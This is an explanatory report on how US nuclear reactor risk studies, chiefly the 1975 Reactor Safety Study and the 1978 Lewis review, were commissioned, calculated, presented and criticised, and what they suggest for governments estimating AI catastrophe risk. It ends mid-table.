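# What commissioned nuclear reactor risk studies teach governments about estimating AI catastrophe risk

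## How a reactor risk study works, and what AI safety institutes do

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex system is to fail badly and how much harm the failure would do. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, estimate the likelihood and harm of each, and add up the results. US nuclear regulators took up the method in the 1970s, when no American commercial reactor had yet released a significant amount of radioactivity, so they could not estimate the risk by counting past accidents. Governments now have a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence (AI). Advanced AI systems might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or might act outside their operators' control, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

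Nuclear risk estimation has a head start of about fifty years on AI risk estimation. Regulators have commissioned several large reactor studies, outsiders have attacked them, and accidents have tested some of their predictions. Some people who work on AI risk take these studies as a model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, name the first of the studies as an inspiration but think its methods fit AI poorly without substantial adaptation.

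### Risk as three questions

The definition of risk most common in the nuclear industry comes from two consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be if it happened. Each scenario s therefore has a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk is the full list of these triplets:

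R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, … N

People often shorten this to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick considered misleading. Suppose one hazard has a one-in-ten chance each year of killing one person, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100,000. Both products come to 0.1 deaths a year, yet few governments would prepare for the two hazards in the same way. Risk studies therefore tend to publish a curve showing, for each size of accident, the yearly chance of one at least that large. Each kind of harm needs its own curve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full-scale study of this kind, had seven, for harms ranging from early deaths to contaminated land, and its staff did not try to combine them into a common unit.

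Of the three questions, "What can go wrong?" is the hardest to answer, because a plant can fail in endless ways and analysts can list only some of them. A study's completeness is the extent to which its analysts have found every scenario that contributes substantially to the risk. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to a report on the Fukushima nuclear accident, makes completeness part of the definition by requiring the set to contain all the triplets, or at least all the important ones. Kaplan and Garrick more modestly suggested adding a row labelled "other" to the list, for everything that nobody had thought of. Analysts then have to estimate a probability for that row, as they do for the rest. They always know that nothing in it has happened yet, because anything that had would have its own row. This evidence is more reassuring the longer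 the technology has been running, so it can't be very reassuring for a new one.

### Event trees and fault trees

When the 1975 study began, its staff could not estimate the frequency of fuel melting by counting accidents, because reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without one (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Even if the true rate were one melt in every 67 reactor-years, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 200. But pumps, valves and diesel generators fail fairly often, in coal plants and chemical works as well as in reactors, and there are records of how often. A PRA estimates the frequency of the rare accident from the frequencies of these ordinary failures.

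An event tree is a diagram that starts from one initiating fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system that may work or fail. Every path through the branches is an accident sequence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the main study, gives a simple example in which a cooling pipe breaks. Five things should then happen: emergency water reaches the core, other equipment strips radioactivity from the air inside the building, heat leaves the building, the emergency water recirculates for as long as the core needs it, and the building stays sealed. Each can succeed or fail, so there are 2⁵, or 32, paths. Many of these make no physical sense. For example, if the first rush of emergency water fails, the core melts, and recirculation can no longer prevent it. Removing such paths leaves 12. The analysts then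 added a thirteenth for a loss of electric power, which would disable the first four functions together.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an invented case. An initiating fault occurs once in 100 years. Two safeguards stand behind it, either of which can prevent the accident, and each fails once in every 100 times that the plant calls on it. If the safeguards fail independently of each other, the frequency of the accident is

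1/100 per year × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per year

or one accident in a million years of operation. A real study does the same for thousands of sequences and adds up those that end in the same kind of accident.

Most large safety systems have not failed often enough for anyone to measure their failure rates directly, so analysts estimate them with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrated this with the electricity supply to a reactor's safety equipment. The equipment needs alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls, so the supply fails if either is lost. The diagram shows this with an OR gate, and the two probabilities very nearly add, so if each current has a 0.001 chance of failing, the supply has about a 0.002 chance. Alternating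 current can come from the public grid or from diesel generators on the site, so it is lost only if both fail. The diagram shows this with an AND gate, and the two probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. The analyst continues down the diagram until every item at the bottom has a failure record, including errors by operators and maintenance crews.

Two competent analysts will usually draw different-looking trees for the same system, and each has to leave out some possible causes as too unlikely to pursue. The study's staff conceded that they had no way to prove a complex tree complete.

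Studies also differ in how far they follow an accident. A Level 1 PRA estimates the core damage frequency, which is the chance per reactor per year of an accident that badly damages the fuel. (Older studies use the term "core melt".) A Level 2 PRA also estimates how much radioactive material would escape, and a Level 3 PRA adds the resulting deaths, injuries and economic losses. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a short public guide published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2016, says the estimates become less precise at each level. It explains that engineers understand a reactor's safety systems well and the behaviour of escaping steam less well, and that nobody can predict the wind direction at the time of an accident.

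### When safeguards fail together

The multiplication above assumes that the failure of the first safeguard does not make the failure of the second more likely. This assumption is false in a common-cause failure, where one cause, such as a fire, disables several safeguards that the analyst had treated as independent. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of the 1975 study that the US regulator published, gives a more ordinary example, in which two pumps fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly.

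Suppose that in the invented case 5% of the first safeguard's failures also take out the second. The other 95% leave the second safeguard with its usual one-in-100 chance of failing. The frequency becomes

1/100 × 1/100 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 5.95/1,000,000 per year

which is roughly six accidents in a million years, about six times the first answer. Neither safeguard has become any less reliable on its own. Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, and the result is very sensitive to it. The table gives the accident frequency for several values, and also shows what a third, identical safeguard would add if the shared cause disables that one too.

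| Share of the first safeguard's failures that disable the others | Accidents per million years, two safeguards | Accidents per million years, three safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.0 |

The third safeguard cuts the risk a hundredfold if the safeguards are fully independent, but only by about a sixth if the shared fraction is 5%. Adding more safeguards of the same kind soon stops helping, and an analyst who assumes independence will greatly overstate the improvement.

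The Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, met this problem in the mid-1960s, when it hired a Californian firm, Research Planning Corporation, to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The firm's estimates ranged from one in a hundred million to one in ten quadrillion per year. Bartel calls these impossibly optimistic and reports that the commission attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents. The staff of the 1975 study therefore spent a substantial part of their effort looking for shared causes. For example, they found that in one type of reactor, three separate emergency systems drew their water from a single tank. The tank appears in all three systems' fault trees, but analysts have to combine the trees to see that its failure could disable all three systems at once.

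Such a search finds only the connections within the model. TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, had estimated its core damage frequency at about one in a million per reactor-year at full power, according to the National Research Council. Its analysts had considered a total loss of power, but they modelled each reactor separately and assumed that a reactor without power could draw some from the one next door. They also left out earthquakes and tsunamis. In March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami struck all the reactors on the site. Units 1, 2 and 3 could not draw power from a neighbouring reactor, and their cores melted. One accident can't show that the estimate was wrong, since rare events do happen, but the faulty assumption about neighbouring reactors is better evidence against it.

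Analysts usually state their uncertainty as an error band, the range within which the true value probably lies. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished a frequency, which one could in principle count, such as accidents per thousand reactor-years, from a probability, which is a degree of confidence. In a good study, analysts therefore state how confident they are in each possible value of the accident frequency. For most component failure rates, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used ranges whose top was ten or a hundred times the bottom. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges to see how widely the final answer varied.

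Suppose that each of the three inputs in the invented case could be three times too high or too low, and that the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The answer could then be about 6.7 times too high or too low (3 to the power √3), so the technique gives a band from about one accident in 6.7 million years to one in 150,000. The 5% common cause alone moves the estimate nearly to the upper edge of that band. An analyst who had missed it would still publish the original band, because the band reflects doubt about the numbers in the tree and doesn't account for missing branches.

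### The agencies, the laboratories and the three studies

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, which critics regarded as a conflict of interest. Congress split the agency with a law dated October 11, 1974, and its two successors opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body of five commissioners, became responsible for civilian nuclear safety and had no duty to promote the industry. The other agency took over energy research and development and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

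National laboratories such as Sandia, Brookhaven and Lawrence Livermore do much of the technical work behind the NRC's decisions. They are large government research centres, most of them now under the Department of Energy. In the late 1970s, Livermore developed methods for assessing earthquake risk for the NRC, and Sandia studied fires and human error. The NRC can thus commission a risk study from an organisation it does not run. In this report, the performing body is the organisation that carries out the study, as distinct from the body that commissions it and the one that reviews it.

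Three large studies stand out in the history of US reactor risk analysis. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400) is often called the Rasmussen report after its director, Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was begun under the Atomic Energy Commission and published under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it analysed two reactors in detail. NUREG-1150, published in December 1990, covered five plants and drew on some fifteen years of further research and operating experience. The State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), published in 2012, examined a few accident scenarios in much greater depth.

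### What AI safety institutes measure

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK government set up the first, the AI Safety Institute, as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the British parliament, describes the UK institute's main role as testing new kinds of AI models, before and after release, for potentially harmful capabilities. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Unlike the NRC, which decides whether a reactor may operate, it does not license anything.

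Such an institute mostly produces capability tests, which measure what a model can do under set conditions. The AI Security Institute recently compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Two recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government could plan around this comparison, but it does not estimate how many people will use an open model to attack a hospital next year, how many of them will succeed, or how bad the damage will be.

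Jackson and colleagues make the same distinction when they call a capability a source of risk and not a risk in itself. Of the three questions, a capability test helps answer what can go wrong and partly answers how likely it is. Another invented case shows how much the test leaves out. An attack has four steps, and an unaided group has a one-in-ten chance at each, so its chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. A test then shows that an AI model raises the chance at one step to one in two. Specialists call this gain uplift, the amount by which access to an AI system raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. The chance of a completed attack rises fivefold, to five in 10,000 per attempt. The same test result could mean one success every 2,000 years on average if one group tries each year, or one every 20 years if the model leads a hundred groups a year to try.

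Common causes matter here too, because an AI model that helps with one step may well help with the others. If it raised the chance of success at each of the four steps to one in two, the overall chance would be one in 16, or 625 times the unaided figure. Most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, who consider that assumption rarely justified. Checking it takes a lot of work, since a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be linked and a model with ten inputs has 45.

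The reactor methods were made for an easier problem in two other respects. First, the 1975 study left deliberate human acts out of its risk estimate, while deliberate misuse is a large part of what worries governments about AI. Second, the older method presumes that engineers can specify most of the ways a system might fail before it does so. A reactor has a fixed design and one purpose, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that engineers can do this for general-purpose AI systems, which people use for almost anything and whose developers cannot fully explain why they produce a given output. These differences do not make a probability of AI catastrophe impossible to estimate, but the "other" row in Kaplan and Garrick's list, which has the least evidence behind it, would probably have to account for more of the total than it does for a reactor.

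A government that wants such an estimate anyway has to settle six matters, all of which the US nuclear regulators have faced at least once:

1. Who should carry out the study: the agency's own staff, a national laboratory, a university, or the companies that know the technology best and have the most to lose from a bad result?
2. Who should review it, and should the reviewers see it before or after the public does?
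3. In what form should the results appear, given that a single number travels furthest and an error band is harder to explain?
4. What should the analysts do about scenarios that nobody has modelled?
5. How often should they update the estimate, when reactor designs last for decades and AI models for months?
6. What may the numbers decide? Officials can let an estimate settle a question by itself, or they can weigh it with other considerations, a practice that the NRC calls risk-informed.

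## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975: who ran it and what its summary claimed

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. A congressional committee had asked for the figures while Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits nuclear companies' liability for accidents and provides government money to compensate the public. Brookhaven's scientists were looking for an upper limit and paid little attention to how likely such an accident was. Opponents of nuclear power quoted their report, WASH-740, for years. In the mid-1960s Brookhaven revised the estimate for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger. The AEC did not publish the revision.

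*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian (Wellock, 2021), describes several reasons the AEC wanted better figures by 1971. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had asked for the unpublished revision, and the AEC refused but promised a new one. A federal court ordered the agency to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental impact statements. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted evidence for the AEC's view that the worst accidents were too improbable to belong in those statements. Congress would also have to decide whether to extend or change the Price-Anderson Act. In August 1972 the AEC's chairman told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency, that an in-house study would provide a basis for recommendations on the act, according to a statement a later NRC chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979).

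The formal objectives, also dated August 1972, were to reach "meaningful conclusions" about accident risks, with the caveat that the results would be imprecise in some respects. Officials privately hoped for more. The AEC's general manager thought the study would "bury" WASH-740, and its chairman, James Schlesinger, expected it to show that reactor designs were far more cautious than necessary.

### Whether to try at all

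Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, met Norman Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan the study. Rasmussen's proposal persuaded Hanauer but also worried him. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered. He had good reason to worry, because the agency's consultants had produced absurdly small accident probabilities in the 1960s. They had also tried working from operating records, but the records were too short to show more than that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that limit would allow two major accidents a year. Rasmussen warned that the new results would lack precision too, and Hanauer accepted that the team might have to learn by trying.

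James Ramey, an influential commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, did not want anyone to calculate the consequences of accidents until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said at a meeting in January 1973. The commission at first restricted the work on consequences. It lifted the restriction in May 1973, after Rasmussen had presented a rough estimate that put the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million, and the worst case at 1,400 early deaths once in 10 billion years. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, and Wellock calls the estimate more judgment than method. The commission therefore saw a reassuring answer before it agreed to the full study. That September, eleven months before the draft appeared, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected the findings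 to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

### The team and the two reactors

Rasmussen directed the study part-time, as a consultant to the AEC. Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran it from day to day. While on loan to the Joint Committee, Levine had recommended that it request such a study. About 60 people contributed a total of 70 person-years over three years. The study's summary put the cost at about $4 million, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, gives $3 million.

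About ten of the participants were AEC employees, most of them on loan from the regulatory staff. The rest came from national laboratories, universities and companies, including fault-tree specialists from Boeing and people from Sandia who analysed failure data and modelled the consequences. Most of the central work took place at AEC headquarters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in the Main Report that the group was independent of the AEC's operating and regulatory branches and had received no direction from the agency beyond a general charter. Wellock's account seems to contradict this. He writes that Ramey micromanaged many parts of the study, including staff assignments, until shortly before leaving the commission in mid-1973. Rasmussen also reported directly to the commissioners, so the team was separate from the AEC's regulators but not from the people who most wanted WASH-740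 buried.

The team analysed one reactor of each main American type, Surry 1 in Virginia (a pressurised water reactor) and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania (a boiling water reactor). It chose them because they were the largest of their types about to start operating. It applied the results to the 100 reactors that the AEC expected to be running by about 1980. The team acknowledged that plants differ, but thought that extrapolating from these two would, if anything, overstate the risk, because later plants had to meet stricter design requirements.

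For each kind of radioactive release, a computer combined the size of the release with the weather and the number of people in its path, and the results included 140,000 combinations. The headline estimate for core melt was about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. This was a median, so the analysts thought the true value was equally likely to be higher or lower. They expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. They put the chance of an accident that soon killed 100 or more people at one in 10 million per reactor-year, and the chance of the largest early death toll they reported, 3,300, at one in a billion.

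The August 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000, roughly sixty times the one in a million that nuclear experts had long assumed. The figure surprised the people who had produced it, and the main causes also differed from what they had expected. Small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more than the sudden rupture of a large pipe or of the reactor vessel, which had dominated the public argument about safety.

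### What reviewers thought of the draft

The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff sent Rasmussen its own review of the study in December 1974 (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). The staff called the study a significant breakthrough and agreed that the risk was very low. They thought the estimated core melt frequency was substantially too high, because the team had assumed that pipes would break ten to a hundred times as often as the staff considered realistic, but they found some of the consequence calculations optimistic.

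Several of the reviewers' technical objections would have raised the estimated risk. The team had used medians where the reviewers thought it should have used means, an error they put at about a factor of two. The difference matters when the possible values are lopsided. If a frequency is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 in a million, the median is 2 but the mean is 4, and long-run losses depend on the mean. The team had also excluded very large earthquakes without working out what they would do to the plant. The reviewers asked for some discussion of fires in cable rooms, a few months before the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. They doubted that two reactors could represent 100 without a list of each one's unusual features, and they noted that the draft stated the uncertainty of the final risk figures without showing how the team had calculated it.

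The reviewers did not add up these corrections. They judged that the pessimistic and optimistic errors together did not overturn the main conclusion. They may well have been right, but they were reviewing the work of colleagues, and their agency needed the answer.

Outsiders wrote as well. About 90 organisations and individuals sent some 1,800 pages of comments, to which the study team replied in an appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). A study group of the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, saw merit in event trees and fault trees for comparing the strengths and weaknesses of reactor systems, but had no confidence in the absolute values of such small probabilities. The team answered that fault trees supplied only part of the smallness. It wrote the chance of a serious accident as a product of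 five factors:

P(initiating fault) × P(safety systems fail) × P(containment fails) × P(weather) × P(people exposed)

The safety systems typically contributed a factor of about 1/100 and the containment building about 1/10, so together they reduced the estimated risk by a factor of only about 1,000. The figures for initiating faults, weather and population came from records and measurements. The team also said that its fault-tree results agreed with operating experience within about a factor of two wherever it could check them. This argument supports the figures for large death tolls well, because they depend on all five factors. It supports the core melt frequency less well, because that depends only on the initiating faults and the safety systems. If the team missed a common cause of failure in those systems, the 1/100 would be too small.

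The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, reviewed the draft with the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. Their ten scientists and engineers also accepted the method as a way to compare designs and find weak points. But they called it technically unsound to use the resulting probabilities as proof that nuclear plants were safe, and they thought the draft understated deaths and acute illnesses by a factor of at least 16. They wrote that this correction alone raised the chance of an accident that killed 2,300 people and injured 5,600 by a factor of 400. They complained that they had too little time and called their conclusions tentative. The Union of Concerned Scientists published a book-length critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), two years after the final version.

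In response to comments on the draft, the team rebuilt its model of consequences. The estimated average number of eventual cancer deaths rose about sevenfold, mainly because the team corrected an error about how long radioactive caesium stays in the environment. Estimated early illnesses rose sixfold, the area needing decontamination fivefold, and the area people would have to leave tenfold. Estimated early deaths stayed within a factor of three of the draft, well below the critics' factor of sixteen. The estimated core melt frequency fell slightly, to the final figure of one in 20,000.

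These revisions also test the draft's error bands, which allowed for consequences up to three times larger or smaller. The team wrote that only one of the new results fell outside that range, but its own list contains four. The team also said that the basic conclusion was unchanged.

The people who wrote the draft also decided which criticisms needed an answer. They changed the study in response to some comments, answered a larger number with explanations, and concluded that the large majority needed no response. They judged the comments in this last group to be editorial, based on a misreading of the draft, outside the study's scope, or disagreements offered without evidence.

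### The Executive Summary and the press release

The final version, published on October 30, 1975, had a Main Report, eleven technical appendices and a twelve-page Executive Summary. Charts in the summary compared reactors with aeroplane crashes, fires, dam failures, hurricanes and meteorites. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 reactors to kill large numbers of people. A table put an individual's yearly chance of death at one in 4,000 from motor vehicles, one in 2 million from lightning and one in 5 billion from reactor accidents.

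The last figure comes from a short calculation in the Main Report. The team expected 100 reactors to cause an average of 0.003 early deaths a year. Dividing that by the about 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of a reactor gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 5 billion. The figure therefore averages over people at very different distances from a reactor and counts only deaths soon after an accident.

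Most of the deaths in the study's own results come later, from cancer. The Main Report lists cancer deaths as a yearly rate that would last about 30 years, so the last column of this table multiplies that rate by 30 to allow comparison with early deaths.

| Chance per reactor-year | Early deaths | Cancer deaths per year | Cancer deaths over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 30 |
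| 1 in 1 million | fewer than 1 | 170 | about 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 | about 14,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 | about 26,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 1,500 | about 45,000 |

The team calculated each kind of harm separately, so a row does not describe a single accident. Even so, an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, which would hardly appear on the summary's charts, could eventually kill about 5,000 people. On average, 100 reactors would cause about two cancer deaths for each year they operated (0.07 × 30), some 700 times the number of early deaths. If those two deaths are spread over the 200 million people then living in the United States, each person's yearly risk is about one in 100 million, fifty times the figure the summary gave for people living near a reactor.

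The summary partly disclosed these deaths. A footnote stated that the charts left out longer-term effects, and a later page had a small table of cancer rates. That table stopped at the one-in-a-million accident, while the text covered early deaths down to one in a billion. The summary never gave a total for cancer deaths over the decades. Another table, of the "most likely consequences" of a core melt, listed fewer than one early death, fewer than one cancer death per year and less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. Those figures were accurate, but they covered only the mildest part of a very wide range of consequences.

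The EPA had objected to much of this in the draft. It thought the comparison of fatalities was inaccurate because it omitted later deaths and compared calculated risks with risks known from experience. It also asked for error bands on the charts and worried that ordinary readers would take the comparison as a judgement that the risk was acceptable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission team replied that nobody had comparable figures for cancers caused by air pollution or chemicals, so it had compared radiation cancers with the normal cancer rate instead. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancer deaths a year, or 1% of the 17,000 that the exposed population would suffer anyway. The team denied making or implying any judgement about acceptability, and the summary contained a sentence to that effect.

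In notes to the charts, the team put the uncertainty of the nuclear figures at a factor of four in the number of deaths and a factor of five in the probability. But neither the one-in-5-billion figure nor the summary's figure for core melt had an error band.

The press release dropped more of the qualifications. Hendrie later reproduced long passages from it, none of which contains an error band or the core melt frequency. They do include the one-in-5-billion figure and the factor of 10,000. The summary applied this factor to accidents with large numbers of deaths, but the press release applied it to "fatal accidents" in general. The NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". The release also said that the study team had carefully considered all of the more than 1,800 pages of comments, but didn't mention how many comments the team had left unanswered.

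### How far the sponsor's interest reached

There is little sign that the AEC's interest lowered the core melt estimate. The commissioners had approved the full study expecting a figure close to one in a million, but the team's figure was many times higher, and the agency's own regulators thought it too high. The team also emphasized human error and failures with a common cause, which was inconvenient for an industry that relied on backup systems.

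The consequence calculations are harder to judge for bias. The four largest corrections between the draft and the final version all raised the estimated harm from accidents, as one would expect if the first calculations had leaned towards reassurance. But four is a small number, and several of these corrections had the same cause, a wrong number for caesium, which looks more like an ordinary mistake. The team did publish the corrected results, with enough detail for outsiders to dispute them.

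The case against the presentation is much stronger. According to Wellock, Ramey added the comparison with everyday risks that became the Executive Summary. He left the commission in 1973, so the sponsor had chosen the comparison before the team had results. Including it was defensible, because few people have a feel for a one-in-a-million chance, and the AEC's regulatory reviewers called it a useful yardstick. But the choice of figures made it misleading. The charts compared calculated early deaths from reactor accidents with recorded deaths from familiar accidents, and left out the kind of death that made up nearly all of the study's own total.

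Adding the cancer deaths would not have reversed the conclusion, because about two deaths a year is still very few compared with the roughly 112,000 accidental deaths in the summary's own table. A more candid summary could have said that the estimated risk was small, that most of the deaths would come decades later, and that the estimate might be wrong by a large factor. An outside review later called the summary a poor description of the study, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement in 1979.

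Splitting up the AEC did not prevent any of this. The NRC had existed for nine months when the summary and the press release came out, but it had taken over the study with its director in place and its draft already public. The summary kept the comparison that an AEC commissioner had asked for.

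## The Lewis review and the NRC's 1979 retraction

Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear regulation, held hearings on the Reactor Safety Study in June 1976. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to convene a group, including critics from outside the agency, to write a new summary of the study, because he thought the existing one was misleading about how certain and comprehensive the conclusions were. He said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that it had also troubled him that people were using the study to help pass the Price-Anderson law.

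The commissioners refused to order a new summary. They replied that the old one expressed its authors' views and that writing others would not change that. They offered instead an independent review of the outside comments on the study and of recent progress in risk assessment. Udall accepted the refusal but insisted that the reviewers concentrate on what the study did and did not establish about reactor safety. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reprints this correspondence with the reviewers' findings. The reviewers' charter was to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess the outside comments and the replies to them, examine the state of the method, and recommend whether and how the NRC should use it in regulating reactors.

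### Seven reviewers with known opinions

The NRC wanted some members who had criticised the study, some who had praised it and some who had taken no position.

| Member | Position when appointed | Earlier connection |
|---|---|---|
| Harold Lewis, chairman | Physicist, University of California, Santa Barbara | Chaired the American Physical Society's reactor safety group in 1975 |
| Robert Budnitz | Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory | Member of the same group |
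| Frank von Hippel | Princeton University | Member of the same group and a published critic of the study |
| Herbert Kouts | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Former head of reactor safety research at the AEC, then of all research at the NRC |
| Walter Loewenstein | Electric Power Research Institute | His institute, which the electric utilities fund, had commented on the study |
| William Rowe | Environmental Protection Agency | His agency had criticised the draft |
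| Fredrik Zachariasen | Physicist, California Institute of Technology | None listed |

Saul Levine, who had run the study from day to day, helped to choose its reviewers. By then he was the NRC's director of research. With the commissioners' approval he approached Lewis, and the two men redrafted the group's charter and drew up the list of members. In the spring of 1978, Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy, and he started in August, a month before the group reported.

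Lewis kept Budnitz on. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, he conceded that some people would think Budnitz compromised, but pointed out that they could object to almost anyone who knew the subject, including himself, Kouts and von Hippel. He had meant the group as a whole to be balanced, not each member to hold a middle position on every issue. The group's findings were severe, which suggests that these ties did little harm, but sceptics would have had good reason to doubt a mild report from the same group.

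The group planned to finish in about six months but took a little over a year. It met twelve times, heard testimony from the industry, the NRC's staff and their critics, and reported on September 7, 1978. Lewis wrote in his covering letter that the commissioners had never tried to influence the result.

### Errors in both directions

Lewis and colleagues called the study a conscientious and honest effort. They judged its method of combining event trees and fault trees to be sound, and they wanted the NRC to use it more widely and more quickly. But they found fault with many of the calculations. They could not say whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow.

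The Lewis reviewers could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's risk estimate was too high or too low, because they had found large errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them. The study dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, which would make the estimate too low. But it also gave plant operators little credit for improvising their way out of trouble, and it often used cautious values for uncertain quantities out of regulatory habit, both of which would make the estimate too high. The errors may have roughly cancelled, but nobody had shown that they did.

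The calculation that annoyed the reviewers most concerned control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, three fail together once in a trillion attempts (10⁻⁴ cubed). If one rod failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all of them, the figure is one in a million (10⁻² × 10⁻⁴). Instead of choosing between the two answers, the team multiplied them and took the square root:

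√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. The arbitrariness of this procedure, the reviewers wrote, "boggles the mind". The one-in-a-trillion figure had no place in the calculation anyway, since it assumes away the common causes that the team was trying to allow for.

By 1978 the NRC's staff had found a better way to estimate the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down. During a test at a reactor in Germany, the shutdown system had turned out not to work, because the plastic coating on its new relays had not cured properly. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of action when a plant needs it is about

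1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 6/100,000

which is four or five times the study's estimate. One failure is thin evidence, but the staff knew of a similar fault that technicians had caught at an American plant before it opened.

The team had also "smoothed" its results. It sorted radioactive releases into categories by size, then added to each category 10% of the probability of the categories next to it. This can greatly inflate the estimate for a rare category. If one category has a probability of one in 10 million and its neighbour one in 100,000, smoothing adds one in a million to the rarer category and makes it look eleven times as likely. The reviewers called the practice "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong", although it had only a small effect on the total and made reactors look more dangerous. They remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had made reactors look safer.

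The reviewers were more lenient about other practices. The study team fitted nearly all its data to a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, even where the data did not look like one. The reviewers thought this rarely caused an error of more than a factor of two or three. They also defended using expert judgement, arguing that racecourse odds are only opinions yet match the results very well over time. They asked analysts to label such judgements clearly and to take extra care with events nobody has experienced, such as the bursting of a large reactor vessel.

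The team made a more serious mistake by extending the results from two reactors to 100 without widening the error bands to allow for differences between plants. The boiling water reactor in the study had an automatic pump shut-off that many others lacked in 1975, and this device cut the calculated chance of one type of core melt tenfold.

The study gave its final probability an uncertainty of a factor of five. Lewis and colleagues concluded that five was too small, but said they did not have time to work out a replacement. They advised analysts to publish an upper and a lower bound, rather than a single figure, where data are scarce.

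### Why the width of the band matters

An error band may look like a footnote to the estimate, but it can change the estimate itself. The study's core melt figure was a median, but the expected number of accidents depends on the mean, which in a log-normal distribution rises with the uncertainty. If there is a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor k of the median, then

σ = ln k / 1.645 and mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

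where σ is the spread of the bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The table keeps the median at one in 20,000 and changes only k. The factors of 10 and 30 are illustrations, since the reviewers did not propose a number.

| Error factor k | Mean as a multiple of the median | Mean core melt frequency per reactor-year | Average time between melts with 100 reactors | Share of the mean that comes from values above the band |
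|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1 in 12,400 | 124 years | 25% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1 in 7,500 | 75 years | 40% |
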